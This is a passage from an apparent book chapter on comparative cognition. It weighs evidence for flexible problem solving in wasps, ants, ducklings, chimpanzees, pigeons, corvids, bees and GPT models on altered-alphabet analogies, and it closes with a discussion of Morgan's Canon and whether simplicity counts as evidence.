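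A wasp that breaks out of the loop may not have noticed anything unusual. If every wasp had a 4 per cent chance of skipping the visit at random each time, about 46 per cent would skip it at some point in fifteen moves. That would be enough to explain Brockmann's numbers. Of the 22 wasps that either broke out or finished, 10 broke out, or 45 per cent. The Peckhams' wasp fits this explanation less well. She broke out within eight moves on each of three days, which would happen only about 2 per cent of the time with the same 4 per cent chance. However, she showed no sign of learning from one day to the next, as she took longest on the last day.

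The cricket test is also less fair than it looks, because moving the cricket hardly threatens the wasp's goal. She can perceive the change, since she finds the cricket and brings it back. After the fifteenth move, Brockmann put the prey where the wasp had left it, and the wasps always drew it in from there. A persistent wasp therefore loses some time but succeeds once the experimenter stops interfering.

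Prey also goes missing in nature, and Brockmann lists six ways this can happen. Fetching the prey and starting again is a sensible inherited response to such accidents, and it looks foolish only when someone causes the same accident forty times in a row.

The visit itself may also be useful. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and re-entering the burrow helps keep the prey from getting stuck on the way in. Walter Teschner saw that some digger wasps go inside to turn around so that they come out facing the prey. To skip the visit, they would have to learn to turn somewhere else. Early reports, including Fabre's, don't make clear whether the wasps were turning around inside. Wasps may also look inside again to check for parasites.

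Teschner also watched a wasp deal with a problem he had not set. She had dug her burrow on a steep sandy slope, and six times she failed to grab her caterpillar quickly enough as she turned at the opening. On the seventh attempt she took it by the middle instead of the front end, dragged it to a point above the opening, braked it with her legs while she turned, and then drew it in. An accidental lapse in the routine is unlikely to have produced these changes, because they dealt with the cause of the earlier failures. Thorndike would have objected that this is one case and that nobody knew what this wasp had done before.

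Baerends found flexibility at a different point in the wasp's work. *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once and supplies each with caterpillars over several days. Baerends used plaster nests so that he could change the number of caterpillars inside. After inspecting a nest, a wasp adjusted how many caterpillars she brought later, sometimes as late as the following day. The same species had repeated the entrance routine up to twenty times. Whether the wasp looks like an automaton or an animal with an impressive memory therefore depends on which part of her work an experimenter disturbs. Her adjustment of the food supply is not strong evidence of general flexibility either, because she has probably evolved to feed larvae that eat at different rates.

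Keijzer suggests that the one-sided story lasted because Fabre's wasp seems to be completely under the experimenter's control, which may make her look like a mechanism. A 2003 experiment by Barrett and Johnson found a similar effect: moving displays that usually looked alive stopped looking alive when viewers could control them. If Keijzer is right, researchers who run disturbance tests should be wary of their own impressions, because they always control part of what the animal experiences.

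### A displaced ant

A desert ant may search for food hundreds of metres from its nest. Once it finds some, it runs straight home. Halina writes that if someone moves the ant and its food before the return journey, the ant runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the original spot, and then searches for its nest in the wrong place.

The ant keeps track of where it is relative to the nest as it walks, a method biologists call path integration. Suppose it walks 30 metres east and 40 metres north before finding food. The nest is then 50 metres to the south-west. If an experimenter carries the ant 100 metres east before it heads home, it will run the same 50 metres in the same direction and end up 100 metres east of its nest.

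This disturbance matters greatly to the ant's goal, but the ant may be unable to perceive it. Its record depends on its own walking, so the record does not change while someone carries it. A blindfolded person might make the same mistake after an unnoticed detour. A fairer test would place a conspicuous landmark beside the nest, let the ant become familiar with it, and then release the ant within sight of it. If the ant ran past the landmark to the wrong place, the case for rigidity would be stronger.

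The ant's ordinary behaviour is also fairly flexible. It can run home by a direct route that it did not take on the way out, and if it does not find the nest, it starts searching instead of running on. The experiment is most useful as evidence of what information the ant relies on.

### Ducklings and abstract relations

A newly hatched duckling learns within minutes to follow a moving object, normally its mother, or a box or a human if that is what it sees. This behaviour, called imprinting, seems rigid, but it requires the duckling to learn something that stays the same when the view changes. A mother duck looks different from every angle, so a duckling that remembered only one view of her would soon lose her.

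Martinho and Kacelnik (2016) tested how abstract imprinting can be in *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*. Wright and Kelly (2017) describe the procedure in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*. Each duckling spent 25 minutes with a pair of objects moving around a circular arena. The two objects were identical for some ducklings and different for others. After half an hour in the dark, each duckling had ten minutes with two new pairs, one matching and one not. Because all of these objects were new to it, the duckling could not rely on a preference for a particular shape or colour.

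Most ducklings preferred the pair with the familiar relation, although they had received no rewards. Lifelines Blog's *Study suggests ducklings understand same vs different* (2016) reports this preference in 32 of 47 ducklings when the objects differed in shape and 45 of 66 when they differed in colour, or 68 per cent in each case.

By comparison, Wright and Kelly report that monkeys and pigeons needed 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn to judge pairs from a set of eight pictures as same or different. They did as well with new pictures as with familiar ones only after the training set had grown to 128 pictures for monkeys and 256 for pigeons. But the two tasks set different standards. The monkeys and pigeons had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time over many trials, whereas the ducklings only had to show a preference, and about a third of them did not show it.

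Hupé (2017), in *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, argued that a more robust statistical analysis casts doubt on the study's conclusions. The ducklings may also have responded to variety without comparing the objects, since two identical objects are more symmetrical and less varied than two different ones.

Martinho-Truswell, McGregor and Kacelnik (2019), in *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity*, tested this possibility with single cubes, each covered in squares of either one colour or several. Of 12 ducklings that had seen multicoloured cubes, 10 moved more often towards a new multicoloured cube than towards a plain one in their first test. The 12 that had seen plain cubes behaved much like ducklings that had seen no cubes. So ducklings can probably imprint on variety, at least when they have seen a lot of it, and this could explain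 some of the earlier result.

*Imprinting on time-structured acoustic stimuli in ducklings* used sounds separated by shorter or longer silences. The ducklings showed only a weak preference for the familiar interval. Given a choice between duck calls and another sound, they approached the duck calls even when the interval was unfamiliar.

Even on the less impressive interpretation, the ducklings generalised a property to objects they had never seen. An inherited mechanism can therefore produce a suitable response to something new, and Halina gives other examples, such as spiders that adjust their webs after catching prey. But the ducklings did not need to solve a problem, and following a pair of plastic shapes does not make a duckling safer. Wright and Kelly ask whether imprinted ducks would later learn an ordinary same/different task faster than other ducks. If they did, it would show that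 they can use the relation for more than choosing what to follow.

### Overriding a habit

The philosopher Susan Sterrett proposed a more specific sign of flexibility. In *Too many instincts*, she says a system shows evidence of intelligence when, in an unfamiliar situation, it overrides an inappropriate habitual response and replaces it with a better one. She argues that Descartes, Hume, Darwin and William James would all have accepted such behaviour as evidence, although they disagreed about which creatures are intelligent.

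Sterrett found the idea in Alan Turing's 1950 paper. In *Turing's two tests for intelligence* (1999), she distinguishes two tests that Turing treated as equivalent. She prefers the one that begins with a party game, in which a man and a woman answer an interrogator's typed questions and the man tries to pass as the woman. In some rounds, a machine takes the man's place with the same aim. The test compares how often the man and the machine succeed. If the man fools the interrogator in 1 per cent of his rounds and the machine in 3 per cent of its own, the machine has done better, even though both did badly.

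In *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test*, Sterrett explains why the man's task of impersonating a woman is a suitable test of intelligence. If the interrogator asks about his hair, his first answer may give him away. He has to notice this, hold the answer back and invent one that a woman might plausibly give. The role need not involve gender, as long as playing it forces people to examine their ingrained responses. Ordinary conversation is a poorer test because people say much of it out of habit, and a habitual reply can be appropriate.

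Her other example comes from *To Tell the Truth*, a television show in which impostors pretended to have another contestant's job. One impostor posing as a sponge diver had to name his most dangerous enemy under water, and he said carelessness. When a panellist insisted on a living creature, he mentioned sharks and barracudas but added that nothing was really dangerous. Sterrett found the answer laughably desperate, yet three of the four panellists voted for him. The answer counts as resourceful because it served his goal of hiding his ignorance, whether or not a real diver would have said it.

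Behaviour meets the criterion if the system has a well-established response, that response would fail in the new situation, and the system produces a better one. Teschner's wasp on the slope comes close, although its established response is an inherited routine rather than a learned habit. A duckling that follows a new pair of objects does not meet the criterion, because it has no contrary habit to overcome. An animal that freezes does not meet it either, because it stops one response without finding another. The criterion will miss some flexible behaviour, such as a good first response to a problem for which the system has no habit. Observers also need to know what the system would normally do to apply it.

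The impersonation game may no longer be a good way to apply the criterion to machines. Playing a woman is difficult for Turing's man because he has spent his life speaking as himself. An LLM is trained on text by all sorts of people, so writing in someone else's manner may be its habit. A better test would put the model in a situation where a strongly trained response is wrong.

### Analogies in an altered alphabet

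Following the order of the alphabet is such a response for an LLM, because that order appears very often in its training text. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change and has to change another in the same way. If *abcd* becomes *abce*, then *ijkl* should become *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place forward.

In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West gave GPT-3 and human participants problems of this kind with a made-up alphabet that began *x y l k w b f z t n*. In this order, *xylk* becomes *xylw*, so *bfzt* should become *bfzn*. A solver who reverts to the ordinary alphabet will answer *bfzu*, because *u* normally follows *t*. To answer correctly, the solver must suppress that response and look up the next letter in the new order.

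Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell varied the alphabet more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They changed the positions of 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to test whether performance falls as the order becomes less familiar. They also used alphabets of symbols, which have no well-known order, so interference from the usual alphabet cannot explain difficulty with them. Some problems had as many as three further complications, such as a larger step between letters. For the simplest problems, Lewis and Mitchell collected 1,876 answers from people and 2,140 from each of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

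The test meets the conditions for a fair disturbance reasonably well. The new order determines the right answer, so it matters to the goal. The prompt includes the new alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell included separate questions to check that the models could use it. A model's training text is also very unlikely to have contained these problems in a randomly altered alphabet.

Hodel and West, and an earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell, had found that GPT models did worse with altered alphabets than with the ordinary one. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), a response to both studies, found the same weakness in GPT-4 but offered a different explanation. To move through an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to find a letter's position in a list and count from there, and GPT-4 may have been bad at counting rather than at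 analogies. It solved the problems at roughly the human level when it could write and run code to do the counting, and did significantly worse when it could not.

This result is good evidence that GPT-4 could recognise the relation between the strings and apply it in a new order, since a counting tool would not have helped much otherwise. But without code, the model still failed to adjust its behaviour to the new alphabet. Whether that counts against its flexibility depends on whether one is assessing the model alone or with its tools, much as scores on the ARC games depended on what the software let a model remember. People also have an advantage because they can run a finger along the printed alphabet.

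All these scores are historical, since GPT-4 dates from 2023. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people who completed them, so GPT-4's difficulties are a poor guide to what current models can do. However, the games are weaker evidence about overriding a habit, because a game without instructions does not prompt one well-practised wrong answer as *bfzt* does.

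## Problem solving that looks like insight

A system that replaces a failing habit with a better response might have worked out that response, remembered it from an earlier problem, inherited it, or tried things until one worked. Someone who sees only the successful act often can't tell which of these happened. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, call this the many-to-one mapping problem, because several cognitive processes can each produce the same behaviour. They recommend looking at errors and biases as well as successes. Even a clever-looking act isn't evidence for one process over another if both would produce it equally often.

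The problem is especially troublesome for insight, partly because researchers use the word in two ways. *The irreconcilability of insight* collects definitions from many studies. Some refer only to observable behaviour, such as solving a problem spontaneously without evident trial and error. Others refer to an inner process, such as building a mental scenario before choosing what to do. On a purely behavioural definition, any animal that suddenly solves a new problem has, by definition, shown insight. The disputes below are about the inner process and how often animals that lack it would behave in the same way.

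### Köhler's chimpanzees

The best-known sudden solutions come from chimpanzees that Wolfgang Köhler studied on Tenerife. His book *The Mentality of Apes* (1925) describes a test on 24 January 1914, when he shut six young chimpanzees in a room with fruit nailed to the roof, about two metres up. A wooden box stood two and a half metres away. All six jumped for the fruit and missed. One of them, Sultan, soon gave up and paced about. Then he stopped in front of the box, tipped it over to within half a metre of the fruit, climbed on it and jumped. He bit into the fruit about five minutes after Köhler had put it up, but only a few seconds after stopping at the box.

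Thorndike's cats had improved gradually, whereas Sultan at first ignored the box, then used it in one continuous action. Köhler took such performances as evidence that a chimpanzee can grasp how the parts of a problem fit together.

Stacking boxes went much less smoothly. On 28 January Sultan put one box under a higher target, fetched another, and waved it around the first without setting it on top. On 8 February he dragged the second box around the room in a temper, then suddenly stood it on the first. The pile was still too low, and when Köhler moved the fruit to an easier spot, Sultan ignored the boxes for a long time. Köhler stacked the boxes for him four times before Sultan built reliably, and gave the other builders similar help three times. One of them, Grande, eventually made towers of four objects.

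Köhler concluded that stacking boxes involved two problems. The chimpanzees could see fairly easily that a second box would help, but they had great difficulty making it stay on the first. At one point he describes Sultan as relying on "planless movements" until the upper box happened to settle. So the original report describes a good deal of trial and error alongside the sudden solutions.

Köhler also reported giving a younger chimpanzee, Koko, a small box as a toy. Koko pushed it about and sat on it. Little more than an hour later, he faced fruit hung out of reach on a wall, with the box a few metres away. After about a quarter of an hour, he solved the problem by dragging the box over and climbing on it. He had just practised something close to both actions. He then failed to repeat the solution properly for nineteen days, sometimes attacking the box, before he mastered it for good.

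No such record exists for most of the group from before they reached Tenerife. Cook and Fowler (2013) point out in *"Insight" in pigeons* that little was known about what these chimpanzees had previously done with boxes. This gap looked more serious after Herbert Birch found in 1945 that young chimpanzees with little experience of sticks mostly failed to rake in food with one, but managed it quickly after three days of playing with sticks. Sultan may have had insight when he stopped in front of the box, but he may also have pushed and climbed on many things before anyone recorded his behaviour.

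When the Tenerife station closed, six of the chimpanzees went to the Berlin zoo. The University of Auckland's *Life stories of famous problem-solving chimps revealed* (2026) reports that contemporary accounts mention the apes re-enacting some of the experiments there years later. A visitor who knew nothing about Tenerife could easily have thought they were solving the problems for the first time.

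### Epstein's pigeons

Nobody can reconstruct Sultan's early experience, but researchers can give another animal a known history. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) did this with eleven pigeons in *'Insight' in the pigeon*. Pigeons do not normally push objects towards targets or climb on objects to reach things.

The researchers taught some of the birds two separate skills. One was to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which appeared at random places along the wall. The other was to climb onto a box fixed in place and peck a toy banana hanging above it. The banana was never present while the birds learned to push. The researchers also left each bird alone with the banana until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood elsewhere, and there was no green spot.

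The first three birds with this training behaved much as Sultan had. They stretched towards the banana, looked back and forth between it and the box, and then rather suddenly began to push. They watched the banana as they pushed and corrected the box's course. When the box was under the banana, they stopped, climbed up and pecked. Cook and Fowler report that these birds solved the problem in under two minutes. The other pigeons were trained differently, so comparing the birds can show which parts of the training mattered.

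| Training | Birds | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards a target, climbing and pecking, no more jumping or flying | 4 | All solved it, one only after 24 minutes because bright filming lights disturbed it |
| The same, but still free to jump and fly | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved it after about 7 |
| Climbing and pecking, and pushing without a target | 2 | Pushed aimlessly; one happened to stop in the right place after more than 14 minutes |
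| Climbing and pecking only | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking only | 2 | Stretched towards a banana hung above the box, then gave up |

Epstein and colleagues explain the successes without assuming that the birds picture the solution in advance. At first the banana and the box prompt competing responses, which makes the bird look puzzled. Reaching for the banana fades quickly because it has not been rewarded lately. The bird then pushes the box, as it has learned to do. Once the box is under the banana, the bird sees the scene in which it learned to climb and peck, so it does both. The researchers call this last step automatic chaining, because one action creates the conditions for the next.

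This account is weakest in explaining why the birds pushed the box towards the banana rather than anywhere else, which Epstein and colleagues admit was unclear. They found that pigeons that had not been trained to peck the banana would not push the box towards it, but began to do so once they had learned to peck it. It seems the banana had to matter to the bird before it could replace the green spot as the target.

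The performance was also new, in that nobody had rewarded these pigeons for pushing a box towards a banana. In a follow-up, *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, Epstein (1987) put the box behind a door, and a pigeon that had also learned to open doors combined all four skills. So the experiments don't explain the solution as a drilled routine, and they leave open whether the birds understood what the box was for.

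Cook and Fowler tested this directly. They first repeated the original result with two pigeons, which solved the problem in 128 and 166 seconds. One had failed an earlier attempt, pushing the box around for twenty minutes, and succeeded only after being trained to stop pushing when there was no target. Cook and Fowler then offered a choice of two boxes, one with a flat top and one that a pigeon could not stand on because a funnel and blunt metal spikes stuck out of it. The birds had learned to push both boxes equally well, and a pigeon that understood the task should have moved only the flat one.

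One pigeon pushed both boxes but never reached the banana. The other reached it in all three of its tests, but in the second test it moved the useless box 302 centimetres and the useful one only 183. When the same bird had only the useful box, it finished in 24 seconds, and 92 per cent of its pushes brought the box nearer the banana. A further test showed that it could tell the boxes apart. Two birds are a very small sample, and a second box might distract a pigeon that did understand what boxes are for, but the results fit chaining better than such understanding.

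The pigeon results weaken the argument that a sudden solution shows insight, though they do not prove that Sultan chained his actions in the same way. Köhler recognised insight by solutions that were sudden, direct and continuous, and the pigeons produced such solutions after being trained in every part. Such a performance is strong evidence of insight only if the animal has not already learned the parts, and nobody knows whether Sultan had.

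### String pulling in ravens and crows

In 1995, Bernd Heinrich described hungry ravens pulling up meat that hung from a branch on a long string. The raven reaches down, pulls up a loop of string, steps on it, lets go with its beak and repeats this until it can reach the meat. Heinrich argued that ravens could work out the effects of their actions in advance. A bird seems unlikely to stumble on the whole sequence at once, because it has several steps and the bird eats only after the last one.

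In *Testing Problem Solving in Ravens*, Heinrich and Bugnyar (2005) repeated the test while controlling for fear of the string, competition and learning from other birds. Six young ravens tried several ways to get the meat, and then five of them suddenly produced the whole sequence. These five also succeeded when they had to pull the string down to bring the meat up. A second group, which was used to strings but had never pulled up meat, failed this version. Heinrich and Bugnyar concluded that rapid learning did not fully explain the results, and that the ravens might partly understand how the string moved the food.

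A bird can also produce a long sequence without planning it if the sight of food getting closer is itself rewarding. Each pull brings the meat closer and each step keeps it there, so the bird receives a small reward after every pull and step, and carries on.

Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010), in *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, tested this explanation on twelve wild-caught New Caledonian crows. Four crows began with the ordinary task. Three got the meat on their first trial, two of them without a wasted action, and the first solutions took 6 to 37 seconds. The researchers then hung the string through a three-centimetre hole in a wooden board, so a crow could see the meat only from directly above, where it is hard to judge whether something is getting nearer.

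The four experienced crows made ten times as many errors with the board as in the ordinary task, although a bird that had worked out what pulling does should have coped fairly well. They followed 56 per cent of their pulls with a step, down from 96 per cent in the ordinary task. They made mistakes in 63 per cent of attempts when they had not looked down the hole first, and in 9 per cent when they had.

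Four crows with no experience of string pulling were tested with the board, and only one got the meat. She needed five trials to get it, pulling the string 40 times in the fifth, and improved gradually. Another pulled the string 188 times and never stepped on it. The researchers gave a last group of four a mirror that showed the meat from the side. Two of these birds succeeded, and they were about as efficient as the experienced crows.

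The crows' most common error was to pull, step once and then give up. Poor coordination could make a bird carry out a plan badly even if it understood the plan, but it does not explain why the bird would abandon the plan after the first success. The small sample is a more serious limitation. With four birds, the probability that all four would get worse by chance is (1/2)⁴, or 0.0625, so the comparison could never have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

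A later experiment strengthened the case. In *An end to insight?*, Taylor, Knaebe and Gray (2012) gave crows and humans a horizontal string task. The humans succeeded, but no crow significantly preferred the string connected to the food, and only one got the food at all.

Feedback also offers a different explanation for the results of Heinrich and Bugnyar's second group. A raven that pulls a string down has to look up at the string and down at the meat, so a beginner may not notice that pulling helps. Birds that have already mastered the movements can keep watching the food. On its own, though, the theory doesn't explain why some species do poorly when every bird tested can presumably learn from rewards. Taylor and colleagues cite a study in which only 6 per cent of goldfinches and 35 per cent of siskins solved the ordinary task within an hour. They suggest that crows and parrots, which have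 larger forebrains, notice the effects of their actions faster.

These crows can respond to feedback in one task and still plan ahead in another. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave the birds problems in which they had to use one tool to get another, with each stage out of sight of the others, and found evidence that the crows kept the later stages in mind.

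### String pulling in bumblebees

In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016) put artificial flowers containing sugar water under a low transparent table, each with a string sticking out. None of 291 untrained bumblebees got at a flower in their first five minutes. Two of the 110 given a second chance succeeded, both after accidentally moving the string while trying to reach the flower.

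Training worked far better. Alem and colleagues moved the flowers under the table in stages, and 23 of 40 bees learned to pull the string, after an average of about five hours of training. Bees also learned from one another. Of 25 that watched a trained bee from a transparent chamber, 15 then pulled the string themselves. When the researchers put one trained bee into each of three colonies, roughly half of the foragers learned the skill, while none did in three colonies without a trained bee.

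The researchers tested what the watching bees had learned by coiling the string so that the first tugs would not move the flower. All 27 bees failed, although they had watched the same demonstration. They had apparently learned where to go but still needed to see the flower move to learn what to do. Three of eight very experienced bees solved the coiled version, so practice can eventually replace the feedback of seeing the flower move.

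Trained bees prefer a string attached to a flower over one with a gap in it, which can make them seem to understand that the string has to be connected. In *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024) conclude that the bees had instead memorised the lollipop shape of a flower on a string and looked for it again. Untrained bees chose between the two strings at random, but in one experiment 17 of 18 trained bees went to the attached string first. When the attached string was coiled, only 11 of 20 chose it, about what guessing would give. Bees that never saw the string and flower joined during training showed no preference for connected strings either.

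Footage of a trained bee choosing and pulling the right string would look much like footage of a clever crow doing the same, but the training record distinguishes them. The bee took hours to learn what some crows did within seconds of touching a string, and that difference remains even if both depend on feedback.

### Betty's hook

The missing information in the previous cases was mostly about the individual, but for Betty, a New Caledonian crow in Oxford, it was about her species. In a study reported in 2002, Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik tested whether Betty and a male, Abel, would choose a hooked wire over a straight one to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. After Abel took the hooked wire away, Betty bent the straight one and pulled up the bucket with it.

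The researchers then offered only straight wire. In ten valid trials, Betty bent the wire and got the food nine times, and Abel got it once with a straight piece. Betty usually wedged one end of the wire or held it with her feet, then pulled the other end sideways with her beak. She had used ready-made wire hooks before, but had not seen anyone bend wire, and had almost no experience with pliable material. Wild crows were known to make hooked tools from plants, but nobody knew that they bent them. It therefore looked as though Betty had seen what shape she needed and invented a way to make it.

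In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that bending tools is part of the species' normal behaviour. They caught wild crows, kept them briefly in aviaries and gave them plant stems for making tools. Ten of the 18 birds bent their tools, and some used techniques very like Betty's, wedging one end and bending the other with the beak. Betty also came from the wild, so she might have bent plant stems before anyone gave her wire, or have inherited a tendency to do so.

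This considerably weakens Betty's wire-bending as evidence of insight. Suppose that half of all New Caledonian crows would bend a pliable tool out of habit when they see food in a tube. Even if every crow with insight would bend it too, bending would be at most twice as likely in a crow with insight as in one without (a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.5, or 2). In 2002, the ratio for the same behaviour seemed enormous because it was natural to suppose that a crow without insight would almost never bend a wire.

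Betty, a New Caledonian crow, repeatedly bent wire into a usable hook and got the bucket out with it, which is less likely to result from a general urge to bend things. In 2006 Weir and Kacelnik reported that she also bent or unbent strips of aluminium, and a habit of bending doesn't readily explain the unbending. Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery reported in 2009 that captive rooks also bent wire into hooks, although rooks do not appear to use tools in the wild. Those rooks had already used ready-made hooks, however, so they knew what a working tool looked like.

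Betty's bending was probably not the invention it seemed, though her control over the result may still have involved some understanding. In a review of its work with captive crows, her research group says that it addresses but does not solve the problem of finding out what animals understand about physical objects (Bluff et al., 2007). A better test of the habit explanation would give many crows some tasks that require a hook and others in which a hook gets in the way. Crows that bend tools from habit should do so in both kinds of task.

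### Ravens that choose a tool in advance

Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath published an experiment in 2017 that seemed to show ravens planning for the future. The birds first learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it. Later they saw the box but had no stone, and the experimenters took the box away. An hour later, the ravens could choose one object from a tray holding the stone and several useless things. The experimenters brought the box back fifteen minutes after that. The ravens chose the stone about 80 per cent of the time and usually opened the box with it. They did at least as well when they had to wait 17 hours for the box, and they often chose the stone over a small treat on the tray.

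In another version, the ravens had to keep a token that they could later exchange for food. According to Valley News, they did better than apes and four-year-old children. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens and apes had evolved similar planning abilities, and that the ravens' planning was not limited to hiding food, which they do in the wild. Two scientists at Cambridge called the results "compelling evidence".

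Johan Lind asked in 2018 whether associative learning could have produced the same choices. He simulated the experiment, along with an earlier one on apes, using a model with two learning rules:

Δv(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The symbols mean the following:

- S is the situation the animal is in, B is what it does, and S′ is the situation that follows.
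- v(S→B) is the strength of the animal's tendency to do B in S.
- u(S′) is the inborn value of the new situation, which is high for food and zero for a stone.
- w(S′) is the value that the new situation has acquired through learning.
- α is the speed of learning, which can differ between the two rules.
- Δ means the change after one experience.

In an invented example, food is worth 10 and α is 0.2. The first time a raven holding the stone gets food from the box, the learned value of holding the stone rises from 0 to 0.2 × 10, or 2. The second time, it rises by 0.2 × (10 − 2), to 3.6. After ten successes it is about 8.9. Picking up the stone now leads to a situation worth 8.9, even though no food follows immediately, so the tendency to pick it up also grows towards that value. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and it is why a dog can learn to work for the sound of a clicker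 that has often come before food.

The model turns these tendencies into choices with a formula that favours the stronger one:

P(B) = e^(β × v(S→B)) / Σ e^(β × v)

The sum covers everything the animal could do in that situation, and β determines how consistently it picks the best option. If the stone's learned value has reached 8.9, a small treat is worth 3 and β is 0.5, the simulated raven takes the stone about 95 per cent of the time. It is only comparing two values it already has, although it appears to be resisting temptation for a future reward. A long wait does not make the choice harder, because the learned values do not fade overnight.

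Lind's simulations reproduced the main patterns in both studies, and he concluded that associative learning might account for them completely. Given the training these ravens had, a process simpler than planning can produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone does not prove that they planned. A reader who saw only the final choice, and did not know how often the stone had already led to food, would have no reason to suspect associative learning.

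A simulation that matches the ravens' results doesn't prove that they learned in this way. The many-to-one problem applies to models as well as to animals. A different program that remembers the box, predicts its return and works out which object will be useful could match the same percentages. A modeller also makes many choices that a raven's brain would have to make for itself. In Lind's model, the modeller supplies "stone" and "box" as ready-made situations and sets the learning speed and starting values. The more freely a modeller can adjust these to fit known results, the less a good fit supports the model. Morgan's Canon addresses the separate question of whether the associative explanation should then be preferred by default.

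A useful next step would be to test a case where the two explanations predict different choices. For example, after training, the experimenters could jam the box and let the ravens discover that it no longer opens. A raven that chooses the stone for its stored value should still take it from the tray, at least at first. A raven that is planning to use the box should lose interest in the stone, much as Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever less for food that had made them ill.

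Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, separated the explanations differently. Their crows saw a baited device, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. Different devices needed different tools, so more than one object on the tray had led to food before. The crows chose the tool that fitted the device they had just seen. A single stored value for each tool cannot explain this, because the right choice among the same tools changed with the device.

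An associative model could still explain the result if it were extended so that remembering a particular device made a crow more likely to take a particular tool. The crows had learned the order of events beforehand, so they had some opportunity to form such associations. To rule these out, an experimenter would need a device that the crows understand but have never opened with the available tool, and a full record of what they had done with the device and the tool.

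## Ruling out simpler explanations

An associative model and a planning model can both fit a raven's choice of tool, and researchers have to decide which to believe until an experiment distinguishes them. Comparative psychologists have usually favoured the associative explanation. Halina quotes a review of research on crows and apes by Amanda Seed and colleagues, who write that researchers usually define animal intelligence "by exclusion", meaning that researchers call complex, flexible behaviour intelligent if neither simple conditioning nor an inherited routine can easily explain it.

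Looking for simple explanations prevents mistakes. In the 1970s, some American arcades had a chicken that played noughts and crosses against customers and seldom lost. Even the psychologist B. F. Skinner, famous for his research on operant conditioning, played several games against one and lost. The chicken had only learned to peck a switch when a light flashed. A computer then chose the move, and the chicken got a few grains of food after the last move.

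Anyone could have settled the question about the chicken by looking at the wiring. When nobody can check like this, the reason to prefer the simpler explanation is less obvious.

### Morgan's Canon

The practice of ruling out simpler explanations follows a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). In its later wording, the rule is that researchers should not interpret an animal's activity "in terms of higher psychological processes, if it can be fairly interpreted" in terms of lower ones.

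Fitzpatrick and Goodrich explain in *Building a science of animal minds* that Morgan distinguished instinct, intelligence and reason. By "intelligence" he meant learning by trial and error, which is roughly what later researchers try to rule out before they call an animal intelligent. Reason, in his sense, requires an animal to think about a relation separately from the things it connects. Morgan watched his terrier Tony learn by trial and error to open a latched gate with his head. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have supposed that Tony understood how the latch held the gate shut.

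A higher process, for Morgan, is one that evolved later, out of a lower one. His argument for the Canon depends on this idea and goes roughly as follows:

1. Minds evolved along with bodies, and the human mind is the most complex so far.
2. People know only their own minds directly, so they have to describe animal minds in human terms.
3. Natural selection develops each mental faculty according to how a species lives, so an animal can be strong in one faculty and weak in another.
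4. Higher faculties evolve out of lower ones, so an animal may have a lower faculty without the higher one.
5. Nobody should therefore assume that an animal has a higher faculty without good reason.
6. Behaviour that a lower process can explain does not provide a good reason.
7. So researchers should attribute such behaviour to the lower process.

Morgan illustrated the second premise with an imaginary chronometer that can think but can explain other timepieces only by reference to its own mechanism. It would assume that a kitchen clock runs on a mainspring because it knows nothing about weights and pendulums. The third premise rules out the assumption that a dog has every human faculty to a lesser degree. A dog might surpass people in one faculty and lack another.

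The sixth premise is too strong, because a behaviour can be evidence for the higher process without ruling out the lower one. In the invented test with open cups, for example, success made it more likely that the raven had the memory, even though smell could also explain the success.

The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. If some animals have evolved a higher faculty and others have not, an observer who does not know which kind she is watching should suspend judgement, because she has no reason yet to think the lower process is more likely.

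Morgan's own practice was more flexible than his rule. He later added that researchers may appeal to higher processes if they have independent evidence that the animal uses them. His experiments also led him to replace an instinctive explanation with a higher one. Following the naturalist Douglas Spalding, he had written that chicks peck accurately and choose good food by instinct. When a correspondent, T. Mann Jones, reported contrary results, Morgan raised chicks in an incubator. They pecked at things as soon as they hatched, but they had to practise seizing food and avoided bad-tasting caterpillars only after trying them.

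### Whether simplicity is evidence

Morgan did not defend his Canon as a version of Occam's razor, though others often do. He wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". A sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than ages of erosion by a river, but it is wrong. Morgan also thought reason was often the simpler explanation of clever behaviour, because one thought can replace a long history of trial and error.

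The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that simplicity counts as evidence only when something about the subject makes simpler explanations more likely to be true or to predict well. Statisticians have one such reason, which is that a model with many adjustable numbers can fit chance patterns in the data and then predict new data badly. That reason favours an associative explanation only if the explanation has fewer adjustable numbers than its rival, and researchers have to check this case by case. Lind's simulation of the ravens, for example, had several adjustable numbers.

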